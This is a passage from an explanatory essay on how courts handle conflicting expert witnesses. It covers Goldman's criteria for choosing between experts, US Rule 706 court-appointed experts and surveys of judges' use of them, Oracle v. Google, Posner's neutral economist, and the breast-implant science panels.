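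Litigation Letter's *Judicial duty to give reasons* reports that *Flannery* soon led to a rash of applications to appeal, because neither judges nor litigants were sure how much detail a judgment needed. In one dispute, over whether a company's equipment had caused an outbreak of mastitis, an udder infection, the claimants' lawyer showed *Flannery* to the trial judge while the judge was delivering his judgment, and the judge added a short addendum. According to the appeal judgment, published by BAILII, a free database of court decisions, even the defendants' lawyer did not claim that the addendum filled the gaps in the judgment.

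In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), the Court of Appeal tried to settle how fully judges must explain their decisions. It held that judges need not discuss every argument or every factor that influenced them, but must identify the issues that were vital to the decision and explain how they resolved them. A fuller explanation may be necessary when a professional's reputation is at stake. isurv's *Cheal v Hale Allen* describes an appeal by a structural engineer whom a judge had found negligent after preferring the claimant's expert. The engineer won the appeal because the judge had not explicitly explained why he rejected the expert who supported the engineer.

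The duty to give reasons makes it awkward for a judge to rely on some bad ones, such as one engineer's deeper voice. But the reasons in a judgment may not be the ones that persuaded the judge, and an appeal court reading a fluent explanation may know no more about engineering than the judge who wrote it.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Philosophers have asked whether a lay person can ever be justified in trusting one expert over another. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

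- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- the number of other experts who agree with each;
- other experts' assessments of the two, including formal credentials;
- signs that either expert has an interest or a bias;
- how often each has been right before.

A lay person may be able to follow an expert's argument and see that it supports the conclusion, but Goldman thinks this is difficult because so many of the premises are technical. The lay person can instead compare how the experts handle objections. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. Goldman admits that this is not conclusive, and that a quick, smooth reply may only show that a lawyer has coached the witness well. A lay person may also mistake an evasion for an answer.

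The number of experts on each side matters less than it seems to, because experts may copy each other. Suppose that engineer X says "the joints were weak" in 80 per cent of cases where joints are weak, and in 40 per cent of cases where they are sound. Her opinion is twice as likely if the joints are weak, so a judge who began at even odds should move to a probability of two thirds. How much a second engineer, Y, adds depends on the last part of this product:

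(odds after both opinions) = (odds before) × P(X says weak | weak) / P(X says weak | sound) × P(Y agrees | X says weak, weak) / P(Y agrees | X says weak, sound)

If Y forms his opinion independently and is as accurate as X, the last ratio is also 2, and the probability rises to 80 per cent. If Y agrees with X nine times out of ten, whether she is right or wrong, the last ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, so his agreement adds nothing, and neither would the agreement of twenty engineers like him. Goldman concludes that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group of followers. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but thinks that Goldman's argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that his principle is not generally true. One possible exception is a follower who is good at choosing whom to follow,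 because his choice of X is evidence about X.

An expert's bias is one of the easier things for a lay person to learn about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. In court, though, both experts usually work for someone with a stake in the case, so evidence about who pays them often counts equally against both.

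Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. An ordinary person cannot predict an eclipse but can look up on the day and see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right probably has real expertise, and can then vouch for others. But Goldman points out that jurors have no opportunity to collect the experts' track records. Many expert opinions in court are also never tested the way an eclipse prediction is. For example, nobody can rebuild the warehouse and see what happens when it snows again. A court's earlier criticism of an expert, of the kind the Academy of Experts describes, shows what another judge thought but may not show whether the expert was right.

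Brewer is more pessimistic. In the 1998 article discussed earlier, he argues that neither credentials nor demeanour can justify a lay person's choice between competing experts. Credentials may expose a fraud, but a lay person may need knowledge of the field to compare two impressive careers. Goldman reports Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially unreliable where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems. The surveys of expert selection suggest that lawyers look for witnesses who sound sure.

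Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". His list gives a lay person some reasons to prefer one expert, but in a well-funded trial the lawyers on both sides have usually tried to make credentials, confidence and polish look equal. The judge then has to choose based on the arguments, as far as he or she can follow them.

### Judges' science and the temptation to compromise

In the best-known test of judges' ability to evaluate scientific evidence, *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 American state trial judges about the criteria that the US Supreme Court had recommended in 1993 for screening such evidence. Most of the judges supported the screening role, but only about 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim should be open to a test that could prove it wrong. About 4 per cent clearly understood what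 an error rate was.

These results are discouraging, but they measure how well judges could explain concepts in an interview. A judge who cannot define falsifiability may still notice that an engineer never measured the snow. The survey is also 25 years old and did not include English judges. It gives more reason to doubt judges' handling of statistics and scientific method than their ability to check an expert's facts.

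A judge who cannot choose between two experts' figures may take the midpoint. This is attractive if both experts are honest and equally skilled, because their errors may partly cancel out. But it also rewards exaggeration, because either side can shift the midpoint by finding a more extreme expert, as in the earlier example of damages estimates.

Some judges clearly worry about compromising between the experts' figures. In *Buffalo Tool & Die*, a 1980 valuation case, the US Tax Court said it suspected both parties of expecting a middle-of-the-road compromise, and warned them that it might adopt one side's figure outright. The warning is evidence of what litigants expected, but much weaker evidence of how often judges compromise. Counting the awards near the midpoint would not settle the question either, because a judge who carefully corrects the mistakes in two partisan valuations will often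 end up somewhere in between.

### The tests applied to the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse judge has both engineers' reports. The owner's engineer assumes the drain was clear and puts the load at 100 kilograms per square metre. The design firm's engineer says the drain was blocked and puts the load at 300. The owner's engineer adds that dull patches on the broken bolts show slow cracking.

The judge begins with the drain. The caretaker produces a photograph from the day before the collapse that shows water standing around it. The owner's engineer started from a false assumption, so his figure of 100 is too low for that part of the roof.

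The other engineer's figure needs checking too. Snow does not get heavier when it melts, so the judge asks where the extra 200 kilograms per square metre came from. The engineer explains that the roof slopes toward the drain, and that meltwater from a wide area had collected in the corner where the collapse began. That is plausible, but each centimetre of water weighs 10 kilograms per square metre, so the extra weight would require at least 20 centimetres of water. The drawings show an overflow opening 10 centimetres above the roof in that corner, and nobody suggests that it was blocked. Under cross-examination, the engineer admits that he forgot the overflow. The water could have added about 100 kilograms per square metre, for a total of about 200.

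This is exactly halfway between the two estimates, but the judge has reasons for it that would survive an appeal. The judge gives the dull patches little weight because neither engineer is a metals specialist and neither sent the bolts to a laboratory.

The judge must still decide whether a sound roof would have held 200 kilograms. The owner's engineer says that the building code required a safety margin of 60 per cent above the design load of 150 kilograms, so the roof should have held 240. If the design firm's engineer accepts this, and nobody has proposed another defect, the judge can find that the joints were probably too weak, and the owner wins even though his engineer was wrong about the drain.

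If the design firm's engineer instead says that sound steel joints of this type can fail at 200 kilograms in extreme cold, and the owner's engineer denies it, the judge can't check either claim against a photograph or a simple calculation. Both engineers may have answered every question put to them. Hand's objection is strongest here, and the judge may have to fall back on the burden of proof.

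## The American rule on court-appointed experts and why judges seldom use it

If the warehouse judge sits in an American federal court, Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets the judge appoint a third engineer to address the dispute over cold steel. Judges already had this power under the common law, and a 1946 rule had set out a procedure for criminal cases. Rule 706, which dates from 1975, covers civil cases too. According to its notes to *Rule 706* (2012), the drafting committee was worried about lawyers who shop for experts, experts who sell their opinions, and reputable experts who avoid litigation. It also expected the mere possibility of an appointment to have a "sobering effect" on party experts.

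### From nomination to payment

The process usually begins with an order to show cause, which requires the parties to explain why the judge should not appoint an expert. The judge can issue this order with or without a request from a party. The judge may ask the parties to nominate candidates, then appoint someone they agree on or someone else. Neither party has a veto, but the expert must consent to serve.

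Willging (1986), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, describes several ways to choose an expert. The federal trial court in Kansas adopted a local rule requiring the judge to appoint whomever the parties agreed on. This gave the parties a reason to agree but bound the judge to their choice. Another method is to get a list of names from a professional body and let each party strike some. The warehouse judge could ask a society of metallurgists for seven names, let each side remove two, and choose from the rest.

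The judge must then tell the expert what to do, either in writing (with a copy in the court's file) or at a conference that the parties can attend. The warehouse judge might ask only whether sound joints of this type can fail under 200 kilograms per square metre in extreme cold. If the judge instead asked why the roof fell, the expert would also have to form a view about the drain, an issue the judge can decide without her.

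The expert must report her findings to the parties. Any party can question her under oath before the trial, in a deposition, and any party or the judge can call her to testify. Every party may cross-examine her, including the one that called her, because she is neutral and parts of her testimony may hurt that party's case.

A court-appointed expert is entitled to reasonable pay. Public funds cover it in criminal cases and in civil cases about compensation for property the government has taken. In other civil cases, the judge decides how much each party pays and when, and the loser usually reimburses the winner. In 1953, the governing body of the federal courts considered using public money in civil cases but rejected the idea.

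In a jury trial, the judge decides whether to tell jurors that the court appointed the expert. Knowing this helps them judge whether the expert has a reason to favour either side. However, the drafting committee reported others' concern that court-appointed experts acquire an undeserved "aura of infallibility". Some judges disclose the appointment and add a warning. *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013) describes a patent case, *Monolithic Power v. O2 Micro*, in which the judge told jurors not to give the neutral expert's opinion more weight simply because the court had ordered the parties to retain him. The appeal court approved.

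Finally, the parties keep the right to call their own experts, so the warehouse judge might hear three engineers. That right matters when most of a profession is wrong, as the fire investigators were in the Willingham case.

The rule sets no standard for when to appoint an expert, does not require a written report, and leaves open whether the judge may talk to the expert in private.

### Technical advisers

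Federal judges can also appoint a technical adviser, much as English judges in shipping cases sit with master mariners. They do this under their general power to run their courts, not under Rule 706. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), an appeal court described such an adviser as a "sounding board" who helps the judge learn the jargon and think through the technical problems. Because the adviser does not supply evidence, the parties have no right to cross-examine him.

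In practice the two roles overlap. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, interviewed federal judges who had used Rule 706, and more than half of those who answered the question had spoken to the expert without the parties present. About half of these judges kept to practical matters such as the expert's availability, but others wanted the expert to teach them privately. One judge, with the parties' permission, had the expert sit beside him throughout a long trial and discussed the evidence with him during breaks. Neither the judge nor the expert told the parties what they had discussed. Another judge asked the expert to check a draft of his judgment for technical errors.

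Private conversation with the expert is probably the quickest way to teach a judge, and one judge who had ruled it out said he would not use an expert again without it. But suppose the adviser in the warehouse case wrongly tells the judge over lunch that this grade of steel never cracks in the cold. Neither side's engineer will hear the remark, so neither can correct it. Some judges dealt with this by telling the parties what the expert had said and letting them respond, which restores much of the protection of cross-examination with little extra effort.

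### How often judges have appointed experts

Cecil and Willging, who worked at the Federal Judicial Center, studied why judges so seldom used the rule. In January 1988 the Center sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 of them, or 20 per cent, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706. Cecil and Willging estimated that there had been about 225 appointments in total, or roughly one for every two judges over their careers to that point. Just over half of the 86 had appointed an expert only once. One judge had done so more than twenty times because he routinely used a neutral doctor when the parties' doctors flatly disagreed about an asbestos injury.

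Of the 385 judges who answered a second question, 87 per cent thought court-appointed experts were likely to be helpful in at least some types of case.

The researchers then interviewed 68 of the judges who had made appointments. Doctors were the most common choice, followed by engineers and then accountants. The engineers were appointed mostly in patent and trade secret disputes. One judge appointed a theologian to testify about whether "secular humanism" had a basis in religion.

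Judges made most of these appointments to deal with one of two problems. Of the 45 judges who had appointed an expert only once, 27 described cases in which both sides had experts, who often flatly contradicted each other. Another 13 described cases in which at least one side had no expert, usually because it could not pay for one.

One judge described a case in which appointing an expert helped resolve a dispute between the parties' experts. The plaintiffs wanted to stop the construction of a school for children with multiple handicaps because they believed the site lay on a seismic fault. Outstanding experts on both sides disagreed bitterly. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved their case, but he thought this unfair because the defendants had refused to allow tests that might have settled the matter. He also disliked deciding a question of children's safety on the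 burden of proof. After the trial, he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge let construction go ahead. The expert helped most by identifying evidence that nobody had collected, rather than by giving a third opinion on the existing evidence.

Later surveys also found many judges unwilling to appoint experts. *Questions from the Bench and Independent Experts* (Jurs 2012) summarises two of them. In the Federal Judicial Center's 1998 survey, 74 per cent of federal judges would not appoint an expert under Rule 706, 16 per cent would do so only when the expert evidence was complex, and 10 per cent would do so more widely. In a 1999 survey of state judges by Dobbin and colleagues, 57 per cent would never appoint one. The surveys used different questions, so they can't establish a trend. They are also more than 25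 years old, which makes them poor evidence of how often judges appoint experts now.

Published decisions are an incomplete record of appointments, because many cases settle before a decision is published. When the Center's researchers searched legal databases in January 1988, they found only 47 reported cases in which a court made an appointment or discussed one at length, while judges remembered about 225. Appointments of economists seem to have been especially rare, though the evidence for this also comes from published cases. Sidak could find only a handful of publicly reported ones by March 2013.

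### Why judges hold back

Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges, including 18 who had never appointed an expert, why their colleagues used the rule so little. Judges could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not appointing an expert | Judges who gave it (of 81) |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such an unusual step | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
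| Difficulty arranging payment | 14 |
| Noticing the need too late | 13 |
| Unfamiliarity with the procedure | 11 |

The most common reason partly reflects how few suitable cases reach trial. Judges most often named patent cases as suitable for a neutral expert, along with product liability and antitrust cases. But of 9,263 federal civil cases that ended during or after a trial in the year to June 1990, only 96 were patent cases and one was an antitrust case. Technical evidence in general was common, though. Of 38 judges who had appointed one expert, 29 said their most recent trial had included some. Most judges evidently thought that they or the jury could handle ordinary disagreements between experts, but the surveys can't show whether they were right.

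Judges' reluctance has also reinforced itself, because courts have treated a description of judges' habits as a reason to keep them. The text of Rule 706 does not restrict it to exceptional cases, but Sidak quotes a federal appeal court's observation that courts have reserved it for "rare and compelling circumstances". Two federal trial courts in New York, citing the 1993 study, called an appointment "an extraordinary activity that is appropriate only in rare instances". Cecil and Willging had used almost the same words to describe how judges saw the procedure.

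Respect for the adversarial system was especially common among judges who had never made an appointment, 13 of whom mentioned it. One judge who had spent thirty years as a litigator did not see why he would be better than the lawyers at finding a first-rate expert. Lawyers seldom ask for neutral experts either. The judge first suggested the appointment in 54 of 61 cases. A party that expects to win with its own expert has little reason to risk a neutral opinion, and a party that doubts its own expert has even less. But the parties formally opposed the appointment in only 16 of 68 cases, perhaps because they did not want the judge to think they feared a neutral opinion.

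Only 6 of 66 judges who had made appointments reported any difficulty finding an expert. In 41 cases the judge chose an expert without suggestions from the parties, and 29 of those choices relied on personal or professional contacts. Some judges asked friends to recommend experts, and a few appointed friends. One consulted his wife, who worked in the relevant field. Cecil and Willging found no sign that these methods had done harm, but their information came from the judges who had made the choices. A judge's former colleagues and clients may also have introduced him to only a narrow range of opinion.

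The 6 in 66 figure also leaves out judges who looked for an expert and gave up. In one dispute between government and industry, every expert the judge considered had ties to one side or the other. Another judge thought true neutrality was so rare that "To appoint an expert is to decide the case." The objection is serious when a profession is divided into camps, because choosing an expert then means choosing a camp. It is much weaker when most specialists would accept the same answer, as they may on the question about cold steel.

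Payment causes the most trouble when a neutral expert would be most useful. If one side cannot afford an expert, the judge hears only the other side's and cannot easily split the cost of a neutral one. The law allows a judge to make the richer party pay everything in advance, but many of the judges said they would rather decide on the evidence they had. In one case, a poor family claimed that toxic chemicals had injured them, and the judge distrusted the defendant's experts. He was particularly reluctant to rule without better evidence because a loss would have prevented the children from suing later. The defendant agreed to pay for a neutral expert, so the judge did not have to order it. Even parties with money sometimes refused to pay for testimony that had hurt them, and a few judges had to enforce payment.

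Late recognition of the need for an expert is mostly a problem in jury trials. Of the 52 appointments whose timing judges described, 31 were made well before trial and 21 immediately before or during it. All but one of these late appointments came in cases without a jury, because a judge sitting alone can pause a trial for weeks, which is hard to do with a jury. The judge in the school case could reopen the evidence only because he was the fact-finder.

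### Whether courts follow their experts too readily

The best-known finding of the 1993 study is that courts nearly always reached the result their experts supported. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the court had resolved the disputed issue consistently with the expert's advice or testimony. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said yes. Two said no, and both had decided on legal grounds that did not depend on the technical question. Another two said the expert had only explained the technical issues, and three had used the expert's information along with other evidence.

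Agreement between a court's decision and the appointed expert's evidence is only weak evidence that judges and juries defer too much to the expert. Judges had generally appointed experts either because the parties had offered no credible expert evidence or because the parties' experts were deadlocked. In the first case, the appointed expert may provide the only usable evidence on the point. In the second, almost any credible third opinion will decide the issue. As Cecil and Willging point out, if the expert's evidence had made no difference, one would have to ask why the judge had wanted it.

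Some agreement would occur even if nobody deferred. Suppose that an expert and a judge independently answer a yes-or-no question and are each right 85 per cent of the time. They will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

They would therefore agree in about 75 per cent of cases, compared with the 88 per cent that the judges reported. If the judge instead had no idea of the answer and would otherwise toss a coin, the judge would have to adopt the expert's answer outright in about three-quarters of cases to reach 88 per cent agreement. That would be heavy deference, but sensible if the expert was usually right. Deference is excessive when it leads the court to follow bad advice, and the study had no independent way of telling which experts were wrong.

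The judges' more detailed answers are mixed. Of the 51 who reported consistent outcomes, 21 volunteered that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the most important one. In a case about working conditions, however, the jury followed a neutral doctor's findings for every one of the many workers he examined, finding sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the employer. In a series of asbestos cases, juries agreed with the neutral expert about the disease in 13 of 16, so they were able to disagree but seldom did. Cecil and Willging were also cautious because laboratory experiments had not shown that jurors give neutral experts extra weight.

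The lack of resistance to the experts is more worrying. Of the 20 judges whose experts had testified, 15 said explicitly that a lawyer had cross-examined the expert, but none suggested that the questioning had unsettled the expert. The drafters of Rule 706 relied on cross-examination to expose a neutral expert's mistakes. But a lawyer may fear offending the judge by attacking an expert the judge selected, and a lawyer whom the expert's report favours has no reason to attack. The parties' own experts are probably a better check, since they can explain what the neutral expert got wrong.

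### Billions of dollars apart in *Oracle v. Google*

In *Oracle v. Google*, Oracle accused Google of infringing its patents and copyrights in mobile software. Before the first trial, Oracle's estimates of its damages ranged from $1.4 billion to $6.1 billion, while Google's ranged from nothing to $100 million. In November 2011, Judge William Alsup appointed the economist James Kearl under Rule 706 to give an independent estimate, citing the parties' "extremely divergent views on damages" and the unusual complexity of the issue.

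A jury that wanted to compromise by splitting the difference would have had no obvious midpoint to choose. The midpoint between Oracle's lowest estimate and Google's highest is $750 million, while the midpoint between Oracle's highest and Google's lowest is $3.05 billion, about four times as much. A jury needs to know which assumptions separate the estimates, and an independent economist could explain them.

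In his instructions, Alsup tried to use Kearl's independence without shielding him from criticism. According to Sidak, Kearl had to write a report and sit for a deposition by fixed deadlines. At trial, each party could cross-examine him and respond to his criticisms of its own expert. The jury would therefore have had to weigh a third estimate along with the other two.

Sidak suggests a more modest role for a neutral economist, who could teach the jury the principles that both sides accept, summarise the rival positions and point out factual errors, without offering his own estimate of damages. This would cost less and leave more of the decision to the jury. It would also be less helpful to jurors who understood the explanation but still could not arrive at a number.

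### An economist's experience of the job

Sidak's article is unusual because he had served as a neutral expert. He is an economist who runs a consulting firm, and in 2012 Judge Richard Posner wanted his advice on damages in two patent cases. Posner, an appeals judge temporarily sitting as a trial judge, had long favoured neutral experts. He had written in a 2002 opinion that judges and jurors might not understand such an expert perfectly but would at least know that "he has no axe to grind".

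The first case, *Apple v. Motorola*, went badly. Posner asked the companies to propose an expert acceptable to both, and they could not. On 14 February 2012, more than thirteen months after the lawsuit began, he nominated Sidak. Apple objected three days later, pointing out that Sidak had published views on patent licensing that conflicted with its position and had written articles with one of Motorola's experts.

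Posner replied that he was confident Sidak would be unbiased but preferred to find someone else. He ordered the two sides' experts to jointly nominate two candidates within a week and warned that he would question them and their lawyers in court if they failed. This eventually produced a neutral expert, who never filed a report. Posner ruled that neither side's damages evidence was good enough to put before a jury and dismissed the case before trial. The damages estimates differed by a factor of 140, which suggested some of the problems that led to his ruling.

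Sidak thinks Apple, perhaps with Motorola's help, succeeded in keeping the neutral expert's opinion from the judge. But Apple's objection was reasonable. Economists who know a disputed subject well have often published opinions about it, and a court that excludes all of them may have to settle for someone who knows less. Posner made the rival experts choose the neutral one, which at least gave both sides some confidence in the result.

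In the second case, *Brandeis University v. East Side Ovens*, Posner nominated Sidak early and nobody objected. His written instructions show how a judge can fill the gaps in Rule 706:

- Sidak was to be "beholden to neither party" and could ask the parties for documents or do research of his own.
- He could talk to the parties' damages experts, with their lawyers present if the parties wished.
- Except on practical arrangements, Posner would talk to him only in the presence of the parties' lawyers.
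- He had to submit a report and sit for a deposition, which Posner would run himself.
- At trial, Posner would introduce him as the court's choice, and he would explain his opinion in simple language before the parties cross-examined him.
- The plaintiff's side would pay half of his bill and the defendants the other half.

The original instructions also barred any attempt to exclude Sidak's evidence. Posner soon changed this to let the parties challenge Sidak's methods as they could any other expert's.

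Posner asked for a "short written report", but Sidak produced 120 double-spaced pages after a team of economists worked full-time for about a month. The team checked the arguments and calculations of all three party experts and ran a statistical analysis that none of those experts had attempted. Sidak discounted his usual rates because everyone involved was learning, and Posner forwarded his bills with an order to pay within a week. Sidak hoped the report would help Posner decide whether to admit the party experts' evidence, but Posner's ruling did not mention it, and Sidak does not know whether Posner used it.

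From this experience, Sidak concludes that the benefits of neutral economists "would surely exceed the costs". He expects a neutral report to cost a plaintiff a quarter to a half as much as its own damages report, and thinks it unlikely to exceed 10 per cent of what both sides spend on outside lawyers. These estimates are guesses, and Sidak might get more work if judges agreed with him. They also leave out the judge's time. A neutral expert has no lawyer to protect him from unfair questioning, so the judge may have to do it, as Posner planned to at the deposition.

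Sidak's main economic argument is that neutral experts encourage settlement. The parties learn from the neutral expert's report how the court is likely to see their estimates, so their expectations move closer together. Even before the report, party experts should avoid extreme figures because they expect a neutral expert to check their work. He compares this with salary arbitration in baseball, where the arbitrator must pick either the player's figure or the team's. An extreme figure is likely to lose, and only three of 163 eligible players went to a hearing in the 2010–11 off-season.

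The comparison is imperfect, because a jury that hears a neutral economist can still choose any amount. The 1993 study also gives the argument only limited support. About a third of the judges who had appointed one expert said they had also threatened to appoint one to encourage settlement, and some thought it worked. But of 22 cases in which the judge appointed an expert before trial, only nine settled before the expert had reported or given advice. These cases are a poor test, since many judges appointed an expert only once they were fairly sure the parties would not settle.

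Sidak also wants neutral experts to be decisive, because courts often have to make yes-or-no decisions and an equivocal academic is little help. This advice is risky, because a judge who followed it would select for confidence, as lawyers already do. The warehouse judge would be better off learning that nobody knows how these joints behave in extreme cold than hearing a neutral engineer's confident guess, even though the owner would then probably lose.

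His advice to appoint early is more persuasive. At the start of a case, the parties do not yet know what they need the neutral expert to say, so they have less reason to fight over the choice. But the judge does not yet know whether the case needs a neutral expert. The warehouse judge learned that the case depended on cold steel only after hearing about the photograph and the overflow. An engineer appointed on the first day would have spent much of her time, at the parties' expense, on a question about the drain that the caretaker's photograph could settle.

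## The science panels in the breast-implant litigation

Judges who use Rule 706 have usually appointed one expert for one case. In 1996, two federal judges each recruited four scientists to help decide whether silicone-gel breast implants cause disease throughout the body. Robert Jones in Oregon needed advice on about 70 lawsuits. Sam Pointer in Alabama was managing the pre-trial stage of implant lawsuits from federal courts across the country, and wanted testimony that any of those courts could use. By October 1999 he had received more than 27,000 cases. Hooper, Cecil and Willging evaluated both experiments for the Federal Judicial Center in *Neutral Science Panels* (2001).

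The women who sued complained of local injuries, such as ruptured implants. They also claimed that silicone had escaped into the body and caused systemic connective-tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Some claimed to have a new, "atypical" disease, which, according to Jones's opinion in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1996), supposedly had hundreds of symptoms, all common in the general population. Scientists without a stake in the dispute were hard to find. *Health Law* (2010), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, reports that the only three scientific experts at the congressional hearings on implants were also paid experts for the plaintiffs.

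### Four advisers in Oregon

In the summer of 1996 the manufacturers asked Jones to exclude the women's expert testimony about systemic disease. Jones wanted help with this decision but did not want four more witnesses, so he appointed technical advisers instead of using Rule 706.

He asked his first cousin Richard Jones, a biochemist and former acting president of a local medical university, for help finding them. The lawyers did not object. Dr Jones collected about 75 names, narrowed them to 31, and contacted those 31 about their availability and any conflicts of interest. He asked the promising candidates for a statement that they had no involvement in the litigation.

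An Oregon rheumatologist (a specialist in joint and connective-tissue disease) had written in a local newspaper that implants did not cause connective-tissue disease, and most of the state's other rheumatologists had endorsed the article. Dr Jones ruled them out and found an uncommitted rheumatologist in Seattle, but the search had excluded people for holding what seems to have been the majority view in the local profession. The first choice for epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, withdrew because of a conflict, and Merwyn Greenlick, who had been helping to screen the candidates, took the job. No local toxicologist was able and willing to serve, so the judge later appointed a biochemist.

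In August, Jones held a four-day hearing with one day for each scientific field. The parties' experts presented their views and then answered questions from the opposing lawyers, the judge and the advisers. Jones did not allow questions about bias or research funding. Afterwards, the parties sent the advisers boxes of articles and videotaped arguments.

Jones then gave the advisers five questions, drafted after he had read the parties' suggestions. He asked, in essence, whether each expert had used sound methods and reliable data, and whether these supported the expert's conclusions and applied to the disease in dispute. He also asked what other evidence could justify a conclusion if epidemiological studies were missing or inconclusive. The advisers were unsure how far they could comment on conclusions, because some lawyers urged them to consider only methods. They wrote separate reports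 without seeing each other's.

The plaintiffs persuaded Jones to let lawyers question the advisers, but only about the scientific basis of their reports and only three days after the lawyers received them. The immunologist had agreed to serve after Jones told her he planned no such hearing. Most of the plaintiffs' lawyers and some of the defence lawyers thought the questioning gave them too little chance to test the reports. One adviser had also contacted the maker of a laboratory instrument to check a disputed measurement, after Jones declined to reopen the evidence. This was sensible science, but it brought in information from outside the hearing.

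Three advisers found little scientific support for the women's claims. Greenlick thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used sound reasoning and methods, but Jones excluded their testimony along with the rest of the plaintiffs' evidence on systemic disease.

His ruling depended partly on the law's standard of proof. Each woman had to show that the implants had probably caused her illness. Epidemiologists measure relative risk, which here means the rate of a disease among women with implants divided by the rate among similar women without them. If implants add cases to those that would have occurred anyway, the proportion of cases among women with implants that the implants caused is:

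(relative risk − 1) / relative risk

At a relative risk of 2, implants would account for half of the disease cases among women who have them. Statistics alone can show that an implant probably caused a particular woman's disease only if the relative risk is above 2. Jones found that none of the 16 epidemiological studies the plaintiffs relied on showed a high enough risk. The plaintiffs could therefore lose even if Greenlick was right about the methods.

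Jones issued his ruling in December 1996 but postponed its effect until Pointer's panel reported.

### A national panel in Alabama

A manufacturer had suggested a national panel to Pointer in 1994, but he thought it would be expensive and that new research would soon make its findings outdated. Two years later, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one because they feared that local panels would multiply and lead courts to exclude their experts. The manufacturers objected. Pointer wondered in a footnote whether they actually wanted the panel, like Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale character who begs his captor not to throw him into the briar patch where he wants to go.

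Pointer appointed the panel under Rule 706. Six people, including a law professor, a mathematician and Dr Jones from Oregon, helped him choose its members. Three of the six had already begun a similar search on behalf of judges in New York. They sold their shares in the roughly twenty companies in the litigation and spoke by telephone with hundreds of scientists over six months.

The selectors wanted active researchers who knew the relevant fields but had not studied implants or taken a public position on them. They searched databases for publications, past testimony and financial ties, then required the leading candidates to complete a form adapted from the National Academy of Sciences. The form covered conflicts of interest, such as a significant investment in a manufacturer, and bias, such as a public commitment to one side of the dispute. It also covered family, close friends and colleagues.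 Putting the questions in writing helped uncover one candidate's conflict. He had reported none by telephone, but refused to sign the form after revealing that he had testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure sum.

The selectors nominated one person for each of four fields, and Pointer accepted them all. Betty Diamond was an immunologist, Barbara Hulka an epidemiologist, Nancy Kerkvliet a toxicologist and Peter Tugwell a rheumatologist. Each had declined at least once before agreeing. The selectors had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year.

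Pointer asked the panel how far existing research provided "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen classic or atypical connective-tissue disease, or immune-system disorders. He also asked whether other qualified people could legitimately disagree with the panel's answers. The second question helps a judge who could not otherwise tell a consensus from one neutral expert's opinion.

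The panel heard the parties' experts at a two-day conference, then ran a second conference itself. One defence lawyer thought the parties' experts were more candid in front of their scientific peers and made admissions that lawyers would not normally have obtained. The parties also supplied more than 35 feet of documents. At Pointer's urging, each side then listed forty priority articles for each panellist. The panellists searched the literature themselves but rarely found anything the parties had not supplied at some point. The parties had evidently gathered the evidence thoroughly, even though Pointer did not trust their experts to assess it impartially.

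Questioning the panellists took much longer than it had in Oregon. In February 1999, each side could question each panellist for three hours but had to submit its questions in advance. In April, the lawyers questioned them again on video over eight days, as they would at a trial. The plaintiffs demanded the panellists' notes and drafts. The manufacturers objected that these were private, like an arbitrator's deliberations, but Pointer ruled that the panellists were witnesses and that their work was generally open to inquiry. He limited how long the panellists had to spend searching for documents and read some disputed notes himself. One panellist testified that she had overwritten each draft because she expected such a request.

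The two panels also differed greatly in cost, as figures from Hooper and colleagues show.

| | Oregon | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of cases | 70 | 27,000 |
| Time from start of selection | About 4 months | About 3 years |
| Selecting and paying the experts | $76,000 | $940,000 |
| Lawyers representing the experts | None | $1.16 million |
| Video editing by December 2000 | None | $165,000 |
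| Who paid | The parties | The judiciary paid $734,000, and the parties paid the other expert costs and the lawyers |

Jones had also asked for public money, but the judiciary's governing body refused, partly because local panels might duplicate or contradict the national one. Pointer's panellists had no experience as expert witnesses, so he appointed lawyers to represent them, and the lawyers cost more than the panel. Even with the lawyers and the editing, the total was about $84 a case, compared with roughly $1,100 in Oregon. This difference favours one shared panel when thousands of cases raise the same question, but it is weak evidence about ordinary lawsuits.

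### What the national panel found

In November 1998 the panel reported no reliable scientific basis for concluding that implants cause the diseases it considered. All four members signed the report, but each wrote a separate chapter. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) reviews their findings in detail.

In the animal studies Kerkvliet examined, silicone had some effect in only two of 17 models of autoimmune disease, and the evidence in those two was weak. Diamond found many poorly designed studies of immune function in women, but no consistent evidence that implants had altered it.

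Hulka combined 20 epidemiological studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical method for pooling results. She found no meaningful or consistent association between implants and connective-tissue disease. The pooled studies were large enough to detect relative risks of about 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the disease. If implants had raised the risk to 1.8, they would have caused 44 per cent of the cases among women who had them:

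(1.8 − 1) / 1.8 = 0.44

Hulka's analysis would therefore probably have detected an increase large enough to meet the Oregon standard. A smaller increase could have gone undetected and still harmed many women. At a relative risk of 1.2, implants would cause one in six cases among women who had them, but no woman could use that statistic to prove that implants caused hers.

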